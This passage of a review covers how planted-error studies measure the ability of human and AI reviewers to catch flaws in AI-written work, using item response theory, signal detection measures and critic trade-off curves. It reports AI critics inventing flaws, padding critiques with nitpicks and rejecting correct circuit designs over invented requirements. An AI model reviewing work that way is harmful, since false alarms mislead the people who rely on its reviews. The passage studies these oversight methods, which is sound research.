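where θ is the reviewer's skill, b is the error's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong reviewers from weak ones. Skill and difficulty share one scale, so, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains, a reviewer whose skill equals an error's difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it.

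Suppose strong reviewers (θ = 1) catch one bug half the time, and weak reviewers (θ = −1) catch another bug half the time. Both bugs have the same raw catch rate, but their difficulties in the model are 1 and −1, respectively. With a = 1, an average reviewer (θ = 0) would catch the first bug 27% of the time and the second 73% of the time.

A computer estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that make the observed catches and misses most likely. This works only if enough of the same errors go to different reviewers. If two groups of reviewers have no errors in common, the model cannot separate a difference in the groups' skill from a difference in how hard their errors were. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) required at least two items for each system and at least three systems for each item in its experiments. *Looks Fine to Me* would meet that minimum, since each participant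 had two silent defects and 11 or 12 people worked on each defect. But two results give very little information about one person's skill. The method suits AI reviewers better, because they can repeatedly check every item in a study.

The form of the answer also affects how often reviewers catch an error by luck, which is rare when they have to describe the error but common when they only vote "flawed" or "sound". For such votes, there is a version of the model with a guessing parameter, which *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines as the chance of a correct answer when the item is much too hard for the person.

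Discrimination can expose badly made errors. If strong reviewers miss an error more often than weak ones do, it may not be an error at all, or the reference description may point to the wrong place. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly uses the answers of a panel of models to assess the questions in AI tests.

These models usually represent a reviewer's skill with a single number. The results of Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that this is too simple for AI reviewers. Two of the strongest systems in their audit were Skepthical, which they built themselves, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with detailed instructions. On the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, the two systems' catches overlapped hardly more than expected by chance given their catch rates, and the same was true of the numerical errors. An error that one system reliably finds may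 be very subtle for the other. Fitting a separate model for each type of error wouldn't solve this, because the systems differ even within a type. Estimating difficulty separately for each kind of reviewer is safer, especially for people and AI systems.

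## When does a reviewer count as having caught the error?

Before researchers can calculate a catch rate, they have to decide which comments count as catches. Reviewers writing in their own words may point to the right line for the wrong reason, or say that something seems off without saying what. The same reviews can therefore produce very different catch rates, depending on whether such comments count.

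### One bug, five comments

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list and leaves the list itself unchanged. The median is the middle value in order of size, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The model writes a function, and a researcher plants a bug in its last line:

```python
def median(values):
    values.sort()
    middle = len(values) // 2
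    if len(values) % 2 == 1:
        return values[middle]
    return (values[middle] + values[middle + 1]) / 2
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the middle values of a four-item list are at positions 1 and 2. The altered line averages positions 2 and 3 instead. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3.5, when the median is 2.5. The function also has a natural error, because `values.sort()` reorders the user's list.

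Under the strict rule, a reviewer's comment counts as catching the error only if it says what is wrong, while under the lenient rule it just has to point to the faulty line or case.

| Comment | Type | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For even lengths, the last line averages the wrong pair." | Exact | Catch | Catch |
| "The last line should use `//`, since a median is a whole number." | Right place, wrong reason | Miss | Catch |
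| "I'm not sure about lists of even length." | Vague unease | Miss | Catch |
| "`sort()` changes the user's list." | A different real bug | Miss | Miss |
| "`len(values) // 2` gives a fraction for odd lengths." | Invented flaw | Miss | Miss |

The catch rate is 20% under the strict rule and 60% under the lenient one. Counting the third comment as a catch has some merit, since it could lead a programmer to test an even-length list and find the bug. But a programmer who followed the second comment would still average the wrong pair and would also round the result down.

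*CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests AI code reviewers against known bugs, has strict and lenient instructions for the model that does the scoring. Under the strict instructions, a comment counts if it describes the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw, while the lenient ones also credit comments that are meaningfully related or clearly useful. Reporting both results would let readers see how much a catch rate depends on the scoring rule.

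### Asking people

Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of misleading summaries to look for the intended criticism in other people's reviews because a longer list of criticisms didn't prove that assisted reviewers had found more flaws. Those reviewers could have been accepting bad comments from the critic. The writers also judged whether each criticism was valid, whatever it was about. They accepted 71% of the criticisms from assisted reviewers and 73% of those from unassisted reviewers, so the critic's help had not noticeably lowered the share of valid criticisms.

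The person who planted a flaw knows exactly what it is, but may also read it into a vague comment. In their evaluations, McAleese and colleagues didn't let contractors rate their own critiques. Raters saw the description of the bug and four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored whether each critique included the bug from 1 to 7, with 4 for "I'm unsure". They also answered separate questions about whether it contained at least one nitpick and at least one "fake problem", meaning an invented flaw.

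The questions are separate because a single score would hide the difference between a critique that explains a serious bug but also makes a false claim and one that makes only two minor but correct points.

The researchers think the raters agreed more on the question about the known bug because it was more objective. But a comment like "I'm not sure about lists of even length" might well get a 4, and the researchers still have to choose a cut-off on the scale to decide whether that counts as a catch.

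It can also be hard to tell a nitpick from an invented flaw. In the `/safedir` example, OpenAI's critic found the security hole but also objected that the program opens files only for reading. That is true but a nitpick, because the user never asked to write to the files. But the critic added that this could create vulnerabilities, which is at best a large exaggeration. One rater could reasonably call the comment a nitpick and another an invented flaw. The form also records only whether a critique has at least one of each, so a critique with six nitpicks can get the same rating as a critique with one.

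### Matching by line and keyword

Software can score reviews much more cheaply. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and ran 900 review sessions. A program gave each comment points for its similarity to each planted error:

- 3 points for naming the same line, or 1 point for a line within five lines of it
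- up to 4 points for keywords, in proportion to the share of the record's keywords that appear in the comment
- 1 point for assigning the same error type

A comment counted as a catch if it scored at least 2 points. The comment about `//` counts as catching the bug in the median function because it names the right line, which earns 3 points. The comment about `sort()` can also count. It refers to a line four above the planted bug, which earns 1 point, and it earns another if the reviewer happens to assign the same error type. A comment that describes the bug exactly but names no line and has a different error type counts only if it contains at least half of the keywords.

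Song acknowledges that a line match alone is enough for a catch, and did not check the program's decisions by hand. The median function is so short that almost every line is close to the bug, so accidental matches would be less common in longer work. Keyword matching may also have put one side of the study's main comparison at a disadvantage. The descriptions were in Korean, as were most of the other reviews, but in one run 20 of the 30 reviews by a fresh session of the model that wrote the work were in English.

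How close a report must be to the error's location can also favour one kind of reviewer. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares a code scanner from the security company Snyk with AI tools on 108 known vulnerabilities, normally counting a report as a match if it is within two lines of the vulnerability. When only exact lines count, Snyk's scanner drops from 89 matches to 85, and Claude Code running Sonnet 5 drops from 73 to 55. Widening the limit to ten lines gives one AI tool 37 more matches and Snyk's scanner none. Some of those 37 are probably correct reports with an imprecise location, but others may concern a different problem nearby, and line numbers can't distinguish the two.

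### Matching by meaning

*PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that AI agents find with those that software maintainers fix. It uses a better test, in which two descriptions match if fixing the root cause of either would also fix the other. Software first filters the pairs by similarity, and a language model then applies the test, at a total cost of about $5–8 per 1,000 findings.

Suppose a sixth reviewer writes that the median function crashes on a list of two values. This comment is a catch because correcting the wrong pair also stops the crash, even though it shares few words with a description about averaging the wrong pair. The comment about `//` fails the test because changing the division leaves the wrong pair in place. The root-cause test is therefore about as strict as the strict rule in the table, but it also accepts a reviewer who describes a symptom. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven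 Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) also accepts a consequence of a known bug, and allows one report to cover several bugs.

The opposite mistake is to give a reviewer credit for reporting a different problem near the error. In one case from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a reviewer named the right function and operation but described a different trigger and a different broken assumption. The study's two model judges and the researchers all rejected the finding.

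The researchers checked 25 cases where the two judges, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, disagreed, and sided with Opus in 21 of them. They also checked 25 cases where the judges agreed and found both right every time. This suggests that people can save effort by checking mainly the disagreements. But 25 correct decisions in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, so the judges could share some mistakes.

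### Scoring by a panel of models

Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI models as judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each judge received a review and a list of the planted errors, then decided which errors the review had caught. The majority verdict counted. If the judges were unsure or split without a clear result, one of them decided again with access to the full paper. All three initially agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, and the second look reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts.

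To compare the panel with a person, one of the researchers scored the reviews of one randomly chosen paper without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system wrote each review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, or 96.2%. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a catch that the researcher rejected.

The 96.2% agreement is less reassuring than it looks. It is high partly because most of the decisions were misses that both the panel and the human recognised. The panel counted 46 catches on that paper (34.8%) and the human counted 41 (31.1%), so the human rejected about one in nine of the panel's catches. With only one paper and one human scorer, the check can't establish who was right in those five cases, but it suggests that the panel was slightly lenient.

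How ties are counted can matter more. When the researchers removed the Google judge and counted every tie between the other two as a miss, the catch rate of their own reviewer, Skepthical, fell by 7.3 percentage points. Its lead over the next-best system on the astrophysics papers shrank from 9.3 points to 2.6. When they counted ties as catches, its rate stayed within 1.7 points of the original, whichever judge they removed.

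### Right verdict, wrong reason

In some studies, reviewers only have to judge whether a piece of work is flawed. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers on 114 pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Each pair contained a correct and a buggy version of the same design. Most of the bugs were natural errors by code-writing models, and engineers had planted the other 17. The reviewer saw the specification and one version, then answered "correct" or "buggy" with a short reason.

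To see how often the reasons were right too, Mahmud audited the explanations behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts. Two models from different companies reviewed each explanation with its source hidden, alongside the specification, both versions of the design and the output of the failed simulation. They labelled an explanation "grounded" if it identified the real defect, "spurious" if it asserted a defect that did not exist, and "vague" if it named nothing concrete. A third model settled disagreements. A human checked the 50 explanations labelled spurious and confirmed that label for 48.

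Overall, 94% of the explanations identified the real defect, so a correct verdict usually meant that the model had found the bug. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, did much worse. It called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them, and it alone accounts for about half of the faulty explanations. Stronger models occasionally made the same kind of mistake. In one design with a faulty reset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both answered "buggy" but objected to a legal piece of syntax and never mentioned the reset.

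In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict first and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. In one, Google's Gemma 4 called a circuit correct and then explained exactly why it was wrong. That response is a miss if scored by its verdict but a catch if scored by its explanation.

The audit has its own weaknesses. The two judges agreed on 93% of the labels, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance because nearly all of the explanations were good. Both also favored models from their own company, by up to 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zubeldia and colleagues looked for the same bias in their panel and found none that could have raised a catch rate, perhaps because matching a review to a list of errors depends less on taste.

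### Real errors that nobody planted

The comment about `sort()` is correct, but it isn't about the planted bug. If every unmatched comment counts as a false alarm, the reviewer loses credit for being right. Suppose a program contains one planted error and three natural ones. A reviewer who reports all four gets one catch and three false alarms, while a reviewer who finds only the planted error gets a perfect score. This distortion grows as reviewers get better at finding natural errors.

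Song counts false alarms this way. Reviewers from other model families produced 1,995 of them. Nobody checked these by hand, so Song acknowledges that some may be real defects.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) looked for real issues missing from its list of known issues by grouping the unmatched comments of 20 review tools on 50 proposed software changes. A concern raised by at least three independent families of tools may well be real, though the tools could share a mistaken belief. At least three entries on the list were also wrong or debatable, including one that objected to a feature of Python 3.13 in a project written for that version. In Mahmud's original set of 120 pairs, six of the "bugs" turned out to be quirks of the simulation, so reviewers were right not to flag them. Those six accounted for half of all the misses.

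One response is not to count false alarms. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports only how many known findings each reviewer recovered, because treating the other comments as wrong would be misleading. However, a reviewer can then improve its score by listing every conceivable problem.

Expert adjudication, in which somebody checks each unmatched comment, is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive and often inconclusive. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models classify general criticisms of unaltered papers as real issues, false alarms or ambiguous. The correlation between pairs of judges was only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.9 when they matched reviews to planted errors. False-alarm counts are therefore much less certain than catch rates, even after adjudication. The treatment of unresolved cases also matters. *PROBE* leaves them out when it calculates the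 share of findings that are valid. If 50 findings were confirmed, 20 rejected and 30 unresolved, that share would be 71%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

Matched clean versions avoid much of this work. Both versions contain the same natural errors, so a difference in how often reviewers object is due to the planted error. Clean versions also help with vague comments. If reviewers are just as unsure about even-length lists when the median function handles them correctly, their doubt doesn't count as a catch. But a clean version can still contain errors that nobody planted. All 12 of Mahmud's models misjudged one design because the specification conflicted with the supposedly correct version.

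The simplest remedy is to add a third category. *CR-Bench-v2* sorts comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise, where a valid suggestion is correct and useful but concerns a different issue. The comment about `sort()` would no longer count against the reviewer. But the category also includes suggestions about style and readability, so a serious natural error can be grouped with a nitpick. It would be better to separate other real errors from style suggestions and to give comments too vague to check their own label. The five comments on the median function would then be one catch, one other real error, one vague comment and two invented flaws.

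## How are hits, false alarms and nitpicks weighed together?

Mahmud's test of AI reviewers on circuit designs used 114 buggy designs and a correct version of each. GPT-4.1 had the higher catch rate, missing only two buggy designs while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four. But GPT-4.1 also called 67 of the correct versions buggy, while Haiku did so for only two.

| | GPT-4.1 objects | GPT-4.1 accepts | Haiku objects | Haiku accepts |
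|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 buggy designs | 112 | 2 | 110 | 4 |
| 114 correct designs | 67 | 47 | 2 | 112 |

A reviewer who objects to everything catches every error, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The top row gives the catch rate, also called the hit rate (H). The bottom row gives the false-alarm rate (F), the share of sound items to which the reviewer objects. GPT-4.1 and Haiku have similar hit rates (98.2% and 96.5%), but GPT-4.1 has a false-alarm rate of 58.8%, compared with 1.8% for Haiku.

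### Separating skill from readiness to object

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because they are better at telling flawed work from sound work, or just because they are quicker to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates these two explanations. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a flaw. Flawed items give more evidence on average, but a sound program can look suspicious and a flawed one can look fine. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

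The theory measures evidence in standard deviations. It uses a function, z, to turn a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. The value z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Most spreadsheets can calculate z.

Suppose a reviewer objects to 84% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones. Only 16% of the sound items exceed the threshold, so it must lie one standard deviation above their average. Since 84% of the flawed items exceed it, it lies one standard deviation below theirs. The two averages are therefore two standard deviations apart. This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity, d′:

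d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed work from sound work at all. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two averages to the threshold:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In the example, c is 0. It is negative for a reviewer who objects readily and positive for one who wants strong evidence first. These three reviewers all have a d′ of 2:

| Reviewer | c | H | F | H − F |
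|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to object | −1 | 98% | 50% | 48% |
| Neutral | 0 | 84% | 16% | 68% |
| Slow to object | 1 | 50% | 2% | 48% |

The first reviewer catches almost twice as many errors as the third but is no better at recognising them. Subtracting F from H doesn't solve the problem, because the difference also changes with the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to report faults. The distinction matters in practice because remedies for reluctance would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing the faults.

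The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for sound and flawed items. Equal spread is doubtful for planted errors, because a set that runs from blatant to very subtle errors probably produces a wider spread of evidence than the sound items do. In that case, d′ will change somewhat with the criterion even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Researchers can detect this problem with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts.

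### Experts checking an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos by changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on 10 aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

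After screening, the study had 26 valid planted errors. The controls were 80 unaltered scores within one point of a reference score. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the controls:

- z(0.44) = −0.15 and z(0.10) = −1.28
- d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13
- c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) = 0.72

The experts had some ability to recognise the errors but were reluctant to flag them. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and wrongly flagged 29% of the controls.

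Their catch rate also rose with the size of the error, from 29% for a gap of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. The controls are the same in each case, so d′ rises from 0.73 to 1.05 and then 1.41. A single d′ for the whole study therefore averages over easy and hard errors and would change with a different mix, so d′ is best for comparing reviewers who worked on the same items.

The five-point scale also provides four pairs of H and F, one for each threshold for an objection. Counting only a rating of 1 as an objection gives one pair, counting 1 and 2 gives another, and so on. Plotting H against F for all the thresholds produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a reviewer who is guessing and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item looks worse to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound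 one.

Dong and colleagues measured an area of 0.77. If the spreads are equal, the area should be the share of a normal curve below d′/√2, which is 0.79 for a d′ of 1.13. The simple formula therefore works reasonably well here. A stricter test is to plot z(H) against z(F) for each threshold, which gives a straight line with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because one researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the experts agreed only moderately in their first ratings. Some of the 10% may be reasonable disagreements rather than mistakes.

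Noticing an error seldom led the experts to change their own score. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was a control. They had scored the videos before seeing the AI's view, and an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their score, so the low revision rate isn't necessarily a failure. The harmful outcome would be moving towards the planted score and away from the reference. That happened in 17% of revisions on planted errors, or under 4% of all ratings of planted errors.

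### Models that reject sound designs

The AI reviewers in Mahmud's test had the opposite tendency. Together, the 12 models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so catch rates barely distinguish them. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. In a comparison that used simple planted bugs, the false-alarm rate was about the same because the correct designs didn't change.

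Mahmud read the rejections and found three recurring causes. Some models misapplied the rules of the hardware language. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a design cut off a number at four bits, but the language automatically widens it to eight. Others invented requirements about timing or reset style that were not in the specification, and some objected to legal features of a newer version of the language.

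By default, the models had to give a verdict before a reason. Mahmud also tried asking for a step-by-step check first and the verdict afterwards. Here are the results for some of the models:

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 3.92 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.89 | −1.16 |
| GPT-4.1, reason first | 91.2% | 19.3% | 2.22 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.4% | 53.5% | 1.85 | −1.01 |
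| GPT-4.1 mini, reason first | 86.0% | 18.4% | 1.98 | −0.09 |
| Gemma 4 | 96.5% | 38.6% | 2.10 | −0.76 |
| Gemma 4, reason first | 96.5% | 15.8% | 2.81 | −0.40 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% with the new order, but its catch rate fell, so the change would have looked harmful in a study that planted bugs and used no clean controls. Accuracy alone is also misleading, because it overstates how much better GPT-4.1 became at recognising bugs. If its criterion had moved to −0.24 while its d′ stayed at 1.89, its accuracy would have reached 82%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from GPT-4.1 being less inclined to report bugs. The same is true of GPT-4.1 mini, whose d′ hardly changed. Gemma 4 is different, because it rejected far fewer correct designs without missing any more bugs.

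These small changes in d′ are uncertain. GPT-4.1's original hit rate depends on just two misses, and one more or one fewer would move its d′ by roughly 0.2. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Haiku is much too large for a shift of that size to matter.

Asking a reviewer to pick the flawed item from a pair should remove the effect of the criterion, the reviewer's readiness to object. The share of correct choices then equals the area under the ROC curve, which would be 91% for GPT-4.1's d′. In a version of this test, Mahmud showed the models both designs and asked which one was correct, but also let them answer "tie" or "neither". GPT-4.1 was right only 73% of the time. It answered "neither" 40 times, so its readiness to object still affected the result.

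Repeating a review doesn't help much either. Mahmud sampled five verdicts per design from each of three models and took the majority, which left accuracy the same or slightly lower. All five verdicts were identical on 93–94% of the designs. Voting can only correct mistakes that vary from one try to the next, and the models were consistently wrong about particular designs.

### Rates of 0 and 1

Gemini 3.8 Flash caught all 114 bugs but rejected 15 of the correct designs. Its hit rate is 1, and because z(1) is infinite, its d′ would be infinite. That would make it infinitely better than Haiku, which is unreasonable because Gemini raised more than seven times as many false alarms.

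One common remedy replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of items. Another, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to all four cells of the table, even when none is zero. For Gemini, the first rule gives a d′ of 3.74 and the second 3.73, both slightly below Haiku's 3.92. If Gemini had missed one bug, its d′ would have been 3.49.

The choice of rule matters more in small studies and for reviewers with extreme criteria. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, simulated thousands of experiments to compare the two rules. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the other could err in either direction. Neither works well for a reviewer who objects to almost everything. With a true d′ of 1, 100 trials and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the log-linear rule gave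 an average estimate of 0.56.

A corrected d′ also depends partly on the length of the test. The first rule turns 10 catches out of 10 into a hit rate of 95%, but it turns 1,000 out of 1,000 into 99.95%. Researchers who report a d′ for a perfect catch rate should therefore include the raw counts.

### What an alarm is worth

Someone who receives a review wants to know how likely an objection is to be right. This depends on H and F, but also on the prevalence, p, which is the share of items that contain an error. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are true is

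pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose reviewers with the experts' rates, H = 0.44 and F = 0.10, check 1,000 items. If 500 are flawed, they raise 220 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 81% of their alarms are true. If only 50 are flawed, they raise 22 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 19% are true. The reviewers' rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are fewer flaws to catch and more sound items to flag by mistake.

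| Reviewer | Flagged items that are flawed, p = 50% | Flagged items that are flawed, p = 5% | Accepted items that are flawed, p = 50% | Accepted items that are flawed, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts checking video scores | 81% | 19% | 38% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 8% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 74% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

Many planted-error studies put a flaw in at least half of the items, which makes alarms look much more reliable than they would be in work where flaws are rare. The calculation also assumes that H and F don't change as errors become rarer, which may not be true of people.

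GPT-4.1's alarms are nearly worthless when flaws are rare, but its acceptances are about as trustworthy as Haiku's. It could therefore serve as a first screen, with a more careful reviewer checking whatever it flags. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar procedure in radiology. After researchers found that radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays partly because their criteria differed, radiologists were told to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict one. A screen saves less work when the first reviewer flags a lot, and GPT-4.1 would send 59% of the sound designs to the second reviewer.

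### Critiques with several comments

A two-by-two table works when a reviewer gives one verdict per item, but a written critique can catch a real flaw and also invent one. Even a single verdict can hide an invented flaw. In Mahmud's test, nine of GPT-4.1's 112 catches cited a defect that did not exist. The table counts each of these as a hit, although it is both a miss and a false alarm.

In a yes-or-no test, F is the number of false alarms divided by the number of sound items. When a reviewer comments freely on a program, F has no fixed denominator, because the reviewer could invent any number of flaws.

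Radiologists face the same problem when they mark suspicious spots on a scan that may contain several lesions or none, and they use free-response analysis to solve it. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of low-dose scans, explains that the vertical axis of a free-response curve shows the share of lesions found, which cannot exceed 1. The horizontal axis shows the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. Each point on the curve shows the results for a different minimum confidence at which a mark counts.

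Researchers need a rule for when a radiologist's mark is close enough to a lesion to count as a hit. *Spatial Localization Accuracy of Radiologists in Free-Response Studies* describes the usual rule, which accepts any mark within a chosen distance of the lesion's centre. The equivalent in code review is matching comments to a planted bug by line number.

For written critiques, the lesions become planted errors and the false marks become invented flaws. Suppose a critic reviews 20 programs with one planted bug each and gives every comment a confidence level:

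| Comments that count | Bugs found | Share of bugs found | Invented flaws | Invented flaws per critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 9 | 45% | 4 | 0.2 |
| High and medium | 13 | 65% | 16 | 0.8 |
| All | 15 | 75% | 50 | 2.5 |

Including the medium-confidence comments adds four bugs and 12 invented flaws, or three invented flaws per extra bug. Including the rest adds two bugs and 34 invented flaws, or 17 per extra bug. A second critic is clearly better if its curve lies above this one, meaning it finds more bugs for any number of invented flaws. If the curves cross, which critic is better depends on how many invented flaws the reader will tolerate.

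The confidence levels have to be informative, though. In Mahmud's test, Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of its 228 verdicts, which leaves almost nothing to plot. For such models, researchers can instead vary the instructions or the length of the critique.

Radiology has two useful variations on this curve. One replaces the average number of false marks with the share of cases that have at least one false mark. McAleese and colleagues had raters record invented flaws this way, which is easier than counting them but doesn't show how many a critique contains. The other gives each lesion a weight. In *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data*, the weights for each patient add up to 1, so that patients with many lesions don't dominate the result. A planted-error study could weight errors in the same way and also give severe errors more weight than minor ones.

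### The price of a nitpick

A nitpick is neither a hit nor a false alarm. Counting nitpicks as hits would reward a critic for listing trivial points, but ignoring them would let the critic add them without penalty, even though someone has to read them.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, offer a better approach. They describe the automatic code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and give a formula for the expected value of a comment:

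value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The reader has to check a comment whether or not it is right, so the harm of a false alarm is any damage beyond that effort, such as an unnecessary change to working code or a loss of trust in the reviewer.

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching a serious bug saves an hour. The comment is worth making if 60P − 5 − 10(1 − P) is above zero, where P is the probability that the comment is correct. P therefore has to exceed 21%. For a smaller problem that would take up 10 minutes if missed, P has to exceed 75%. A nitpick that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct, because its value is 2 − 5 = −3 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

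With the same figures, whether an alarm is worth checking depends on how common flaws are. When half the items are flawed, 81% of the experts' alarms are true, well above the 21% needed to make checking worthwhile for a serious bug. When one item in twenty is flawed, only 19% are true, so the average alarm is no longer worth checking.

The harm that false alarms and nitpicks do in practice is harder to estimate. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful. But a programmer can also change code because of a nitpick, or because of an invented flaw that sounds convincing.

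Trębacz and colleagues let a reviewer meant for people's daily work miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. But for automatic checks while training code-writing models, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no person has to read each alarm.

They also distinguish changes that trade catches against false alarms from changes that improve both. Instructions ranged from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to a request for as many findings as possible, and asking for more findings brought both more catches and more false alarms. Access to the whole project and the ability to run code helped the reviewer find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. In signal detection theory, the instructions change the criterion, while the extra access improves sensitivity.

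### OpenAI's trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues had drawn a similar curve for CriticGPT in 2024. They noticed throughout their project that a critic was more likely to catch a bug if it made more claims, but longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and invented flaws. They therefore developed a search method that lets them choose how much a critic should write without retraining it:

1. They force the critic to start by quoting a passage of the code, then sample four versions of what follows.
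2. A reward model trained on ratings of critiques scores the versions, and the best two survive.
3. They force each survivor to quote another passage and sample four continuations.
4. They repeat this until there have been four rounds, which produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. They choose the critique with the highest total of its reward model score and a length bonus for each quoted passage.

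Suppose the search produces three critiques:

| Critique | Quoted passages | Reward model score | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

With no bonus, the method picks the short critique that the reward model scores highest. A larger bonus makes it pick critiques with more comments, even if they score lower. The researchers tried four bonuses, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages per critique, and they used the third setting for most of their results. As the bonus rose, the critiques became more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims.

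The reward model matters as much as the bonus because it has to distinguish useful extra comments from padding. It learned from raters, so it can still give a convincing invented flaw a high score. The critic matters too, because although the same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, no setting made them as free of spurious claims as CriticGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which point on the curve best helps raters. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting, training a model on each and comparing the results, which was too expensive. The advice from Trębacz and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because raters who read critiques while producing training data combine features of both uses. Their judgements train a model, which favours catching as many flaws as possible, but a person still has to check every comment and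 may believe a false one.

The curve also covers only flawed programs. The researchers drew it from code in which an earlier rater had found a clear problem, and their other test set held programs in which contractors had planted bugs. A spurious claim about a flawed program does count against the critic, but neither set measures how often it would object to a sound one. This gap is serious for this method because all 28 candidates begin with a quoted passage for the critic to comment on, so the search cannot return an empty critique when the code has no flaws.

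## How many planted errors do people catch when no AI critic helps?

Reviewers who work without a critic typically catch between a quarter and a half of planted errors. The evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, from the study of AI-scored teaching videos by Dong and colleagues, and from two experiments on other kinds of work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in an AI assistant's advice on everyday decisions, such as which lock to buy. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) planted problems in small programs. For comparison, the table also includes a result on natural errors from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), which asked programmers to judge AI-written assertions, lines of code that check a program's result.

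| Study | Reviewers | Flawed items | What counts as a catch | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 Python users | 71 functions | Fixing the defect | 39% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 90 adults recruited online | 180 pieces of advice | Naming the error when asking for changes | 38% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 scores | Disagreeing with the score | 44% |
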